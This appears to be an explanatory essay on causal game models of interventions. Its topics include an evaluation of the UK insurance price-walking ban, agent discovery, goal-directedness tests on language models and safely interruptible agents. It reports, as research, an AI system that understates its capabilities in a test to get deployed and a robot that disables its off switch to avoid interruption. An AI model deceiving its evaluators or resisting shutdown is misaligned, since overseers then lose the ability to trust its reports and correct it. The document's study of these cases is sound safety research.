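| Average price | 2019–2021 | 2022 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
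| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 |

In home insurance, the price gap between new and existing customers fell from £95 to £49, almost entirely because new customers paid more. In motor insurance, new customers had already been paying slightly more, and the gap widened to £109. Chan and colleagues count the wider gap as a success too, because long-standing motor customers are a lower risk on average and so were overpaying when they paid nearly as much as new ones.

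These figures can't show what the ban did, because costs also changed. The amount home insurers expected to pay in claims rose by 49%, for example, partly because of inflation. A constant price for existing customers might therefore mean that the ban, or something else, saved them money.

The ban applied to every firm, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Chan and colleagues instead compared policies that the ban affected more with policies that it affected less, a method called continuous difference-in-differences. They grouped policies by insurer, sales channel and type of cover, and measured how steeply each group's profit margins rose with each year a customer stayed. Then they checked whether prices in the groups with the steepest margin increases fell relative to prices in the other groups.

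The ban lowered the average price of motor insurance by an estimated £6.63 per policy (95% confidence interval £0.68 to £12.59). With 27.9 million policies a year, that comes to about £1.6 billion over ten years (£163 million to £3.0 billion), compared with the forecast of £2.5 billion. The estimated effect for home insurance was not statistically significant.

Even the motor interval is probably too narrow. The FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025) explains that the calculation treats each group's price walking as known exactly, although it is an estimate. Allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate could lower the bottom of the interval from 68p to zero.

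A bigger problem is that the method assumes the ban had no effect on groups without price walking. The annex acknowledges that this may be false. A firm that had to cut prices in one group could raise them in another, and a firm that had never used price walking could raise its prices because its rivals had stopped making cheap introductory offers. Either response would make the ban look more helpful than it was.

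The calculation also adjusts for each month, to remove inflation and anything else that moves all prices together. If the ban led every insurer to charge more, as in the model, the adjustment would remove that increase too. The evaluation therefore can't show whether adaptation raised prices across the market, as the model predicted, and finding no effect in home insurance is compatible with either a market-wide increase or none.

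Chan and colleagues suggest that weaker competition may explain the difference between the two markets. The ten largest firms had about 80% of the home market and 65% of the motor market. It's also possible that the ban affected home prices too little for the method to detect.

### How firms adapted

Many firms told the FCA that they had changed their pricing before January 2022 to comply in time. We'd expect this with a pre-policy intervention, but it makes the effect harder to measure, because prices from before the start date may already reflect the ban. The annex suggests that the estimated effect might otherwise have been larger.

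Average prices fell between the last quarter of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022, by 5.9% for motor insurance and by between 6.6% and 12% for the different types of home insurance, and then rose. These changes don't reliably show the two answers in sequence, with firms first complying and then adapting. Because of the early changes, the fall doesn't isolate the response of firms caught by surprise, and inflation pushed up the later prices.

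The evidence on switching is also mixed. Chan and colleagues couldn't observe switching directly, so they measured the share of customers who didn't renew with the same firm. Between 2020 and 2022, this share fell from 26% to 25% in home insurance and rose from 39% to 40% in motor insurance. In both markets, newer customers became more likely to leave and long-standing customers became less likely to. This fits the aims of the package, since the FCA had made it easier to leave and had reduced the penalty for staying.

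Firms may also have adapted in ways the model leaves out. In the model, firms choose only a price, but real firms can also launch new products and brands. Chan and colleagues describe how a firm could attract customers to a cheap new brand, raise that brand's prices for everyone once it had grown, and then start again with another. New and renewing customers of each brand would pay the same, but customers who stayed would still pay more.

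A firm could also introduce a basic policy for new customers and relabel its existing one as a premium product. The comparison site Go.Compare found that the number of "essentials" car policies, which cost less and cover less, almost tripled after the ban. Chan and colleagues found no general reduction in the features included in policies, although a quarter of the firms in their sample didn't sell essentials policies. The managing director of the consumer group Fairer Finance called it "strange" that the FCA had tried to distance itself from the idea that its rules had accelerated the loss of cover. Household budgets were under pressure at the time, so demand for cheaper insurance might have grown even without the ban.

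## A change that only some players know about

In the insurance example, either every firm knew about the ban before setting its prices or none did. Sometimes only some of the agents know about a change. Mishra and colleagues describe a job market in which the worker has an outside offer that the firm doesn't know about, and the firm has new hiring quotas that the worker doesn't know about. The outside offer is pre-policy for the worker and post-policy for the firm.

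*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* therefore gives each agent its own set of visible interventions, the ones it can adapt to. Hammond and colleagues had tied pre-policy interventions to mechanism variables and post-policy interventions to object-level variables. Mishra and colleagues drop this link, so a change to either kind of variable can be visible to all, some or none of the agents.

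In the university game, suppose the firm's hiring system stops receiving information about degrees. The firm can't miss this change, because its old rule depends on that information. It has to treat all applicants alike, and it hires them all, since the average worker is worth hiring. If workers also know about the change, nobody studies and each gets a payoff of 5. If they don't know and were playing the mixed equilibrium, half of the hard-working ones still study for a degree that no longer has any effect, and the average payoff for workers is 4.75.

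### Four basic changes

Mishra and colleagues build every intervention out of four primitive ones:

- Fix an object-level variable by giving it a new probability rule, as when the harbour authority keeps the ferry in port without warning.
- Fix a mechanism variable, such as the odds of a calm sea. For a decision, this means replacing the rationality relation.
- Add an object-level variable, with its own rule and arrows. For example, the café owner might start to receive a weather forecast.
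- Remove an object-level variable and all its arrows.

The first of these is redundant, because removing a variable and adding it back with a new rule has the same effect. Each way of fixing a variable also has an inverse that restores the original. Adding or removing a single arrow counts as fixing the variable it points to. For example, hiding degrees from the firm means fixing the firm's decision so that the degree is no longer one of its parents.

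Every primitive except fixing a mechanism can change which mechanisms are relevant to which decision rules, so we may have to redraw the arrows between them. For example, hiding degrees also removes the arrow from the worker's decision rule to the firm's, since a firm that can't see degrees doesn't need to know who gets them. Mishra and colleagues call this a side effect and prove it happens whenever a change cuts every path that made one mechanism relevant to the other.

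Their Theorem 1 states that the four primitives are sound and complete. They define an intervention as a change that turns the set of probability distributions that the agents' rational choices could produce in the old game into the corresponding set for a new game. Soundness means that every primitive is an intervention in this sense, and completeness means that any such intervention can be carried out as a sequence of primitives.

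The proof of completeness turns one game into another by adding every variable of the new game, removing every variable of the old one, and then giving each decision its new rationality relation. The theorem therefore guarantees that any change can be made, but because the proof replaces the whole game, it gives little indication of which changes are simple. When the two games overlap, as they usually will, a much shorter sequence of steps is enough.

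### Putting the changes in order

The order of interventions matters because a later one can override an earlier one. If the harbour authority orders the ferry to stay in port and then orders it to sail, the ferry sails, but it stays in port if the authority gives those orders in reverse order.

Mishra and colleagues also use the order to keep track of who knows what. Their Theorem 2 states that, whatever each agent sees, we can arrange primitive interventions into an ordered list of sets P_0, P_1, …, P_m so that every agent i has a place j in the list where

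I^i(M) = (P_j ∘ … ∘ P_0)(M)

Here M is the original game and I^i is the set of interventions visible to agent i. The right-hand side is the game we get by applying P_0 first, then P_1, and so on up to P_j. So if we make the changes one set at a time, at some point the game is the one that agent i sees.

Such a list is easy to write if we can rank the agents so that each sees everything the previous one does, and perhaps more. The case of the worker with an outside offer and the firm with quotas is harder, because each knows something the other doesn't. The proof covers such cases by undoing changes. First we add the outside offer, which gives the game as the worker sees it. Then we withdraw the offer and impose the quotas, which gives the game as the firm sees it. The construction in the proof ends there, so we need one more step, putting the offer back, to find out what actually happens.

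### Solving the game in stages

Algorithm 1 uses this list to answer questions about the game. At each place in the list, it has four steps:

1. Apply the next set of changes.
2. Find an equilibrium of the resulting game, keeping any frozen policies fixed.
3. Freeze the policies of the agents who see no further changes.
4. Move on to the next set, or stop if there are none left.

At the end, every decision has a rule, and we can work out the probability of any event in the usual way.

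As printed, the algorithm freezes each group's policies before applying the set of changes that the group is supposed to see. This appears to be a mistake, because Theorem 2 includes that set among the changes visible to the group, and the paper's examples don't work in the printed order. For instance, the follower who learns of a commitment to B would keep playing L.

The older definitions describe the two extremes. An intervention is fully post-policy if every agent's place comes before the first change, and fully pre-policy if every agent's place comes after the last one.

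Suppose that in the ferry game, a rise in fuel prices costs the skipper 3 more per trip. The skipper knows about the rise, but the café owner doesn't. Sailing now loses money in any weather, so the skipper never sails. The natural way to apply the algorithm is to start with the less informed agent. We solve the original game, freeze the café owner's policy at "always open", raise the price of fuel and then solve for the skipper. The ferry stays in port, and the café owner loses 2 every day.

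But Theorem 2 also allows the opposite order. We raise the price, freeze the skipper's policy at "never sail", put the price back to its old level, solve for the café owner's policy and then raise the price again. The owner sees no rise in the price of fuel, as the theorem requires, but information about the rise still reaches the owner through the skipper's frozen policy. The owner's best response to a skipper who never sails is to stay shut, so the owner now gets 0.

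Both lists satisfy the theorem, but they give different answers. The theorem guarantees that each agent sees the right changes to the game. It doesn't determine what each agent expects the others to do, which also affects that agent's best response.

Starting with the less informed agent avoids the leak, but it assumes that the better-informed agent knows exactly what the other doesn't know. The café owner chooses as if the skipper saw the same game, whereas the skipper responds to what the owner will actually do.

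The algorithm has two further limits. First, when it solves a game, it picks one equilibrium at random, so it doesn't return the full set of answers that Hammond and colleagues ask for. A single run can show that a claim is false in some equilibrium, but not that it is true in all of them. We could recover the whole set by following every equilibrium at every stage, but the branches multiply, and some games, including the university game, have infinitely many equilibria. Second, a game may have no equilibrium to pick, like the insurance market after the ban if firms can't randomise.

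The other limit, which Mishra and colleagues acknowledge, is that the computation is intractable in general, as is almost any probability calculation in a Bayesian network. They expect such algorithms to be practical only for games with few agents, few actions and sparsely connected graphs, and they leave a more efficient version to future work.

### Two prisoners and a longer sentence

Mishra and colleagues apply partial visibility to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Alice and Bob are prisoners who can each cooperate with the other or defect. Each prisoner's payoff is minus the number of years he or she spends in jail, with Alice's payoff listed first.

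| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| Alice defects | 0, −5 | −2, −2 |

Each prisoner does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, with a total payoff of −4. The paper considers a sadistic designer who wants to keep them in jail as long as possible, and assumes that the prisoners don't randomise.

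One intervention lowers each prisoner's payoff for mutual defection from −2 to −3. Alice still prefers defecting, because −3 is better than the −5 she would get by cooperating with a defector. The same is true for Bob, so they both defect and their total payoff falls to −6. The outcome is the same whether both prisoners, one, or neither know about the change, even though each payoff table has an arrow into its owner's decision rule.

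The same is true of any payoff for mutual defection above −5. Below −5, it matters whether the prisoners know about the change. Suppose each prisoner now serves six years if both defect. The best response to a defector is then to cooperate and serve five.

| Who knows about the six years | Alice | Bob | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Defects | Defects | −12 |
| Only Alice, who knows that Bob doesn't | Cooperates | Defects | −5 |
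| Only Alice, who thinks that Bob knows too | Cooperates or defects | Defects | −5 or −12 |
| Both, and each knows that the other does | One cooperates and the other defects | | −5 |

If Alice knows that Bob hasn't heard about the change, she can be sure that he will defect, so she cooperates and Bob goes free. If she wrongly thinks he has heard, she may expect him to cooperate. In that case she defects, and they both spend six years in jail. Alice knows the same facts about the jail sentences in both cases, but she has different beliefs about what Bob knows.

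### A reward that only Alice hears about

The paper's other example is a reward. The designer raises the payoff for mutual cooperation from −1 each to 0, so that both prisoners would go free, and makes the change visible only to Alice. According to Mishra and colleagues, she now sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, while Bob still sees only mutual defection. If Alice is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and Bob defects, the expected total is

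½ × (−5 + 0) + ½ × (−2 − 2) = −4.5

An offer of a reward has therefore made the prisoners worse off by half a year in total.

The paper describes two ways of doing this. In one, the reward is real, but the designer hides it from Bob. In the other, the designer tells Alice about a reward and then withdraws it before Bob chooses, which deceives Alice about her own payoffs. The paper gives −4.5 for both.

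We can check this by following the algorithm. When the reward is real, we solve the original game, freeze Bob's policy at "defect", add the reward and then solve for Alice's policy. Since Bob is certain to defect, Alice would get −5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. She defects, and the total stays at −4.

To model the withdrawal of the reward, we solve the game with the reward in place for both prisoners and then freeze Alice's policy. Half the time, the algorithm returns the equilibrium in which they both cooperate. After the withdrawal, Bob defects, and the average total is −4.5. So the paper's figure is correct for the deception but not for the real reward.

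The two procedures differ in what Alice thinks Bob knows. When the reward is real, she chooses believing that Bob hasn't heard of it, whereas in the deception she chooses as if he had heard of it too. A reward for mutual cooperation benefits her only if Bob also cooperates, and he has no reason to cooperate if he doesn't know about it.

Even if she thinks he does know, her reason to cooperate is weak. Let q be the probability that Bob cooperates. Alice's expected payoff is −5(1 − q) if she cooperates and −2(1 − q) if she defects. These are equal only when q is 1. Otherwise defecting is better, so any doubt that Bob will cooperate makes her defect. With a larger reward, she could cooperate despite some doubt. If mutual cooperation gave each prisoner a payoff of 1 instead of 0, Alice would be willing to cooperate whenever q was at least 3/4.

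The figure of −4.5 also relies on the assumption that the two equilibria are equally likely, which nothing in the game supports. If the answer were defined as the set of values from the two equilibria, it would be {−5, −4} for the deception. That set shows that the false offer can make things worse for the prisoners, but not how likely that is.

### Beliefs about what others know

To describe a partly visible change fully, we have to specify who knows about it, who each agent thinks knows about it, and perhaps further levels of belief. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends multi-agent influence diagrams, the graphs that causal games are based on, to represent these beliefs. The standard diagrams assume that everyone knows the game, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. Hammond and colleagues make the same assumption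 and note that relaxing it would add complications.

In the extended version, a subjective model S consists of a game M^S and, for each agent i, a probability distribution P_i^S over the subjective models that might be correct. One model, S*, describes the real situation. Each model includes the agents' beliefs about models, so it can represent beliefs about beliefs to any depth. The only condition is that agents are certain of their own beliefs. For example, Alice might consider one model in which there is a reward and Bob knows about it, and another in which there is a reward but Bob thinks he is playing the original game.

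Their main example is a human deciding whether to deploy an AI system, which has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. The human can see which it has and is testing whether the system reports its capabilities honestly. The system wrongly believes that the test is for dangerous capabilities, that the human can learn its capabilities only from its report, and that the human will deploy it if it reports low ones. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying.

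Foxabbott and colleagues conclude that the system always reports low capabilities and the human deploys it only when the report is true. With their payoffs, the system averages 0.8 and the human 0.9. If the system had known what the test was for, it could have reported honestly, and both would have got 1. We can think of this as a change of test that only the human can see, and here hiding the change harms both.

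Nash equilibria still exist in these games under standard conditions, but Foxabbott and colleagues argue that they can be poor predictions. In their example, the human is certain that the test is for honesty, so any plan for a test of capabilities is a best response, including deploying at random. But the system believes that the test is for capabilities. An equilibrium can therefore require the system to expect random behaviour from a human it considers rational.

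They propose a different method, the recursive best response, for beliefs that stop at some finite depth. At the deepest level of belief, we assume a policy for everyone except one agent, which leaves that agent with an ordinary decision problem. We solve it, treat the solution as the agent's fixed policy one level up, and continue until every agent in the real game has a policy. This method fixes policies as Algorithm 1 does, but mostly within one agent's beliefs about another.

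We can apply the method to Alice, using the larger reward that gives each prisoner 1 for mutual cooperation. As before, Bob doesn't know about the reward and defects.

| What Alice believes | What she expects Bob to do | What she does | Actual total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob hasn't heard of the reward | Defect | Defect | −4 |
| Bob has heard, and expects her to cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | −5 |
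| Bob has heard, and expects her to defect | Defect | Defect | −4 |

Each set of beliefs gives one answer, so we don't need to pick an equilibrium at random. But we do have to know, or assume, what Alice believes about Bob's expectations. With the paper's smaller reward, that isn't enough, because if Bob expected Alice to cooperate, he would get 0 whatever he did, and she couldn't predict his choice without knowing how he breaks ties.

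Some secret changes don't need this machinery. Suppose both prisoners know that the designer secretly offers Alice a reward in one case out of ten. We can model this as an ordinary causal game by adding a chance variable that only Alice sees, much as we did for the outsider in the leader-follower game. This works because the prisoners share a common prior, meaning that they start from the same probabilities and their beliefs differ only because of what each has learned since. The method fails if Bob is certain that there is no reward when there is one, because no common prior could then give the real situation a probability above zero.

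Agents may also disagree about the arrows in the graph. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) describes games in which the players agree on which causal graphs are possible but have private beliefs about how likely each one is, as well as beliefs about one another's beliefs.

Knowledge of policies raises the same problem, as the leak in the ferry game suggests. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) uses a formal logic that specifies separately who has been told whose strategy and who knows that they have been told. In one of its examples, an agent can work out what a second agent will infer from its action only if it knows that the second agent has been told the first's strategy. A similar description of the ferry game would have to specify both whether the café owner knows the skipper's new policy and whether the owner has heard about the price of fuel.

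## Testing whether a system is an agent

In every game so far, we knew which variables were decisions and who made them. With a machine learning system this can be unclear, and *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes finding out by experiment. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would choose a different policy if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

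We test whether a system is an agent with a pre-policy intervention. We change the mechanism that links the system's actions to their results, give the system a chance to respond, and check whether its decision rule has changed. A post-policy intervention can't distinguish agents from other systems, because it leaves every decision rule as it was.

### A mouse on ice

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

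The game has three object-level variables, which are the mouse's choice, its final position and its payoff. The choice has an arrow into the position, and the position has an arrow into the payoff. Their mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness p and the cheese odds q. If the mouse goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½)

Going right is therefore best when p and q are both above ½ or both below ½, and going left is best when one is above ½ and the other is below. We can use the formula to compare a mouse that can adapt with one whose policy is fixed at "go right".

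| Change | Frozen mouse finds cheese | Adapting mouse finds cheese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70%, going right |
| Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 30% | 70%, going left |
| Ice usually reverses the move (p = 0.25) | 30% | 70%, going left |
| Both of these | 70% | 70%, going right |
| Slightly more ice (p = 0.6) | 58% | 58%, going right |

Before any change, we can't tell the mouse from a clockwork toy that always turns right. We can tell them apart by moving the cheese or reversing the effect of the ice. The last two rows show that an agent may keep its old policy even when it could change it, because that policy may still be the best one. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a system isn't an agent until we have tried several changes.

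The mouse needs a way to find out about the change, so Kenton and colleagues suggest letting it play many rounds and learn from earlier ones. If the new odds apply in every round, the mouse can learn them, and the change is pre-policy. If the experimenter moves the cheese in a single round after the mouse has finished learning, the change is post-policy.

### Recovering decisions and goals

The discovery algorithm starts with a list of variables divided into object-level variables and mechanisms, but without labels for decisions or utilities. It first looks for arrows between them. For each pair, the experimenter holds all the other variables fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. In the mouse's case, the decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese odds, neither of which responds to anything.

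The next step is to find out what the mouse cares about for its own sake. Suppose the experimenter makes the payoff independent of the mouse's position, so that the mouse gets cheese equally often on either side. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Applying the same test to the payoff changes nothing, because the payoff has no further effects to cut off, so the mouse still responds to changes in the cheese odds.

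The experimenter then checks whether the mouse changes its rule for the sake of its choice's effects, by making its position independent of its choice. If the mouse slides left or right at random whatever it does, moving the cheese gives it no reason to change its rule. If it still changed its rule, it would not be doing so for the sake of those effects. The mouse must know about this intervention too, so it is also pre-policy.

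Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanisms terminal if it remains when the source's variable is cut off from its effects, but disappears when the target's variable is cut off from its own. The arrow from the cheese odds to the decision rule is terminal, so the algorithm labels the payoff a utility and the mouse's choice a decision. It labels the position a chance variable. In larger games, decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

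They prove that the algorithm recovers the correct game graph under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group through the effects of its decisions on its own utilities, and no two agents share a utility.
2. Agents play best responses in every situation, whichever mechanisms the experimenter changes.
3. An agent that is indifferent between several rules always breaks the tie in the same way.
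4. Only decision rules have terminal arrows into them.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

Without the third assumption, a system that switched between equally good rules for no reason would seem to be adapting. The first assumption excludes some games of practical interest. For example, if a robot and a human share one utility, the algorithm treats them as a single agent. It can also miss an agent whose action affects only somebody else's payoff. Such an agent might benefit by committing to a rule that changes the other's behaviour, like the leader who committed to B, but best response doesn't account for this.

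Kenton and colleagues also use mechanised graphs to question a proposed design for a content recommender. The design rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, so as not to reward it for changing those opinions. The ordinary game graph has no path from users' changed opinions to the reward, so the design looks safe. But if developers fit the user model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model, and therefore the policy the recommender learns. The system then adapts to its own influence on opinions, even though the game graph shows no incentive to do so.

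### With and without the training process

In reinforcement learning (RL), a training process adjusts a system's policy to earn more reward. Suppose we replace the mouse with a neural network, train it until it always goes right, and then freeze its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). If the cheese moves to the left, the network keeps going right and finds it 30% of the time. If we train it again after the move, it learns to go left and finds the cheese 70% of the time. So the network passes the test only when we count its training process as part of the system.

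Kenton and colleagues accept this result. They compare the network to a thermostat connected to a heater that somebody has altered to cool the room. The thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. The thermostat together with its design process is therefore an agent, but the thermostat alone is not.

The two verdicts on the network are consistent because they describe different systems, one with training and one without. After the cheese moves, the frozen network should keep turning right, while a version retrained after the move should turn left. To this extent the definition correctly places the adaptation in the training, and a verdict is incomplete unless it says whether the system includes training.

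The label "agent" obscures some important differences. A frozen network might find its way to the cheese from any square of a large maze, but the definition would still put it in the same class as the rock. Counting the creation process as part of the system can also make the test too broad. If a plumber chose the rock to fit the pipe, the rock and the plumber together pass the test.

Kenton and colleagues reply that the relevant notion of agency often includes the creation process, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. In a comment on zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022), the first author's forum post about the paper, co-author Tom Everitt says that even a spinal reflex reflects a decision by evolution, since the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. He suggests a narrower class of "proper agents", which can adapt without being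 redesigned, retrained or re-evolved. Humans would belong to this class and ants probably wouldn't, though he describes his ideas about it as half-developed.

### The choice of variables and the cost of experiments

The result of the test also depends on which variables we include. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the accuracy of its readings. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and accuracy is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if we leave out the blueprint, and the utility if we leave out accuracy. They consider all three descriptions reasonable, since labels such as "decision" have meaning only relative to a choice of variables. A later version of their abstract, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, states that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

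Dividing the variables into mechanisms and object-level variables is harder to defend as a free choice. In another comment on the forum post, Ryan Carey objects that a physical system doesn't come with such a division, so there is no full procedure for identifying agents. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out that we can draw the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and that the algorithm finds an agent only if they are included. Suppose the mouse can see the cheese. If we treat the cheese's location as something the mouse observes, the mouse always follows the same rule, "go towards the cheese". If we treat the location as a mechanism and the direction the mouse takes as its rule, the rule changes whenever the cheese moves.

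Everitt replies to Carey that repetition supplies a natural division. The paper's example is a program that repeatedly chooses between options and receives a reward. The first round's result depends on the odds of a reward, and the program's rule in the second round depends on that result. If we leave the first round's choice and result out of the graph, an arrow from the odds to the rule remains. An arrow between mechanisms can therefore stand for ordinary learning from experience. This answer works for the mouse that learns over many rounds, but it leaves open how long a round is and which earlier rounds to count. For a spinal reflex, the relevant rounds would be generations.

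The experiments may also take a long time. In reply to a commenter, zac_kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, which is roughly the number of pairs to check, and suggested merging variables if there were too many. But to rule out an arrow between a pair, the procedure in the paper has to try every combination of values for all the other variables. With 20 variables of two values each, there are only 380 ordered pairs but up to about 10 million experiments. The paper mentions that more efficient methods exist, but they require further assumptions.

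Merging variables doesn't make each experiment less work either, and for an RL system one experiment can mean a complete training run. Finding an arrow takes far fewer runs than ruling one out, since two runs that produce clearly different rules may be enough. Everitt considers practical algorithms "almost irrelevant" because he sees the main value of the work as clarifying concepts such as agency and influence. That is a fair defence of the definition, but accepting it means giving up much of the definition's use as a test for large systems.

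### Scoring a fixed policy

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require retraining, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how well we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal. For each average payoff that is possible, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which gives a range of models from very bad to perfect at the task. They then pick the model that best predicts the system's actions and compare it with random guessing:

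MEG = average of [log P(action | best model) − log P(action | random choice)]

The score for several decisions is the sum of the terms for each. In one example, a mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also does so 80% of the time, and its average log probability is −0.50. Random guessing averages −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two actions.

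The frozen mouse on the ice, which always goes right, also scores 0.69 on MEG. It keeps this score after the cheese moves to the left, because MEG gives the worst possible policy as high a score as the best one. (MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign would distinguish them.) The clockwork toy gets the same scores, so we can't tell from a single fixed action whether anything chose it for the sake of the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as an amount of evidence, and 0.69 is only as much evidence as one correct guess about a coin toss provides. Longer tasks can provide more.

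MEG also can't distinguish means from ends, which the discovery algorithm can. In the icy mouse example, the mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese only through its position. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases a system scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the final one. Only an experiment that breaks the link between position and cheese would show which one the mouse cares about.

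"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG, its measure of how goal-directed a policy is, in a small simulated world where the route to the goal runs beside a cliff and wind sometimes blows the agent towards the edge. As the share of random actions in a policy rose from 10% to 50%, the policy's MEG score for the true goal fell from 2.4 to 0.2. In another test, the goal was enlarged from one square to four, and the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies can reach an easier goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to.

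The method also has limitations. It doesn't require retraining the system, but it does require being able to run other policies in the system's environment, so a recording of its behaviour isn't enough. The result again depends on the choice of variables. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the "goal" is to take the actions it takes, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. MEG is measured only over situations that the policy actually meets, so the result may not hold elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring it under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do with adaptation, might help distinguish true goals from accidental ones.

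### Related tests on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures like MEG mix up goals and abilities. A mouse that goes the wrong way 20% of the time might be careless, or it might be trying hard with a poor sense of smell. They instead ask how much of its ability a model uses:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

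"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" estimated each model's abilities from separate subtasks, then gave it a larger task that combined them, such as building the tallest tower from blocks whose heights it could measure only roughly. The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

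In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing what an action achieves. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model picked up the key in every run. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked it up in 17% of runs.

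This resembles the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues' test requires, but a fixed rule such as "fetch the key if there is a door" would produce most of the same difference, because the model could see the whole maze, including any door. The model also sometimes went to the key when it was useless. Without the door, 75% of the model's mistaken moves were towards the key, and when two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

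Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is not enough to identify a system's goals, because the system may fail for lack of ability or behave well only while that serves some other goal. They therefore also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity. The classifiers recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map.

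## Interrupting a reinforcement learning robot

Whether a change during training is pre-policy depends on the learning algorithm. A network can't adapt to a change once its weights are frozen, but it doesn't necessarily adapt to every change that happens before then. If an operator stops two robots equally often throughout their training, a robot with one algorithm can learn to allow for the interruptions, while a robot with another learns to act as if they never happened.

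Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that can either stay inside and sort boxes or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so the designer gives it a higher reward. But it rains half the time, and then the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Suppose that carrying a box earns 10, sorting earns 6 and a trip that the operator stops earns 0. (The first two are Orseau and Armstrong's rewards multiplied by ten, and we ignore the time it takes to go outside.)

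A robot trained without interruptions goes out, because a trip earns 10 and staying in earns 6. If the operator then starts stopping half of its trips and the robot keeps its policy, it averages 5, which is the post-policy answer. A robot that trains with the interruptions and counts them as part of the world learns that a trip earns only 5 on average, so it stays in and earns 6, which is the pre-policy answer. A third robot might train with the same interruptions but ignore them. It would keep going out and average 5, the post-policy answer, even though the interruptions began on the first day of training.

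Orseau and Armstrong regard the robot that stays inside as the problem, even though it earns more reward. The operator meant only to deal with the rain, and the boxes outside still need carrying.

The problem gets worse if the robot can reach its own off switch. Suppose disabling the switch reduces its reward by 1. A robot that takes interruptions into account would then get 9 by disabling the switch and going out, which beats the 6 from staying in. A robot that ignores interruptions expects 10 from leaving the switch alone and 9 from disabling it, so it doesn't disable it. But it also has no reason to protect the switch, and if disabling it didn't reduce the reward, the robot would be indifferent between disabling it and leaving it alone.

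### How an algorithm comes to ignore interruptions

The simplest reinforcement learning algorithms keep a table of values. Each entry estimates the total reward that will follow from taking a certain action in a certain state. The robot usually takes the action with the highest value and sometimes tries a random one. After each step, it moves the entry for the action it has just taken towards a target, and two well-known algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ only in that target:

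Q-learning: reward + γ × highest value of any action in the next state

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the action that the robot actually takes next

Here γ is a discount on later rewards, which we can set to 1.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. The operator makes the robot take the action "stop" instead of "carry". Both algorithms therefore learn that, once outside, carrying is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. Q-learning uses the higher of these values, so it values going outside at 10. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot takes next, which is "stop" half the time, so it values going outside at 5 and the robot stays in.

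A small change to Sarsa removes the difference. In Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa, the target uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the action the operator imposed. If the robot picks at random between carrying and stopping 10% of the time and otherwise carries, Safe Sarsa values a trip at 9.5, because it accounts for the robot's own random stops but not the operator's.

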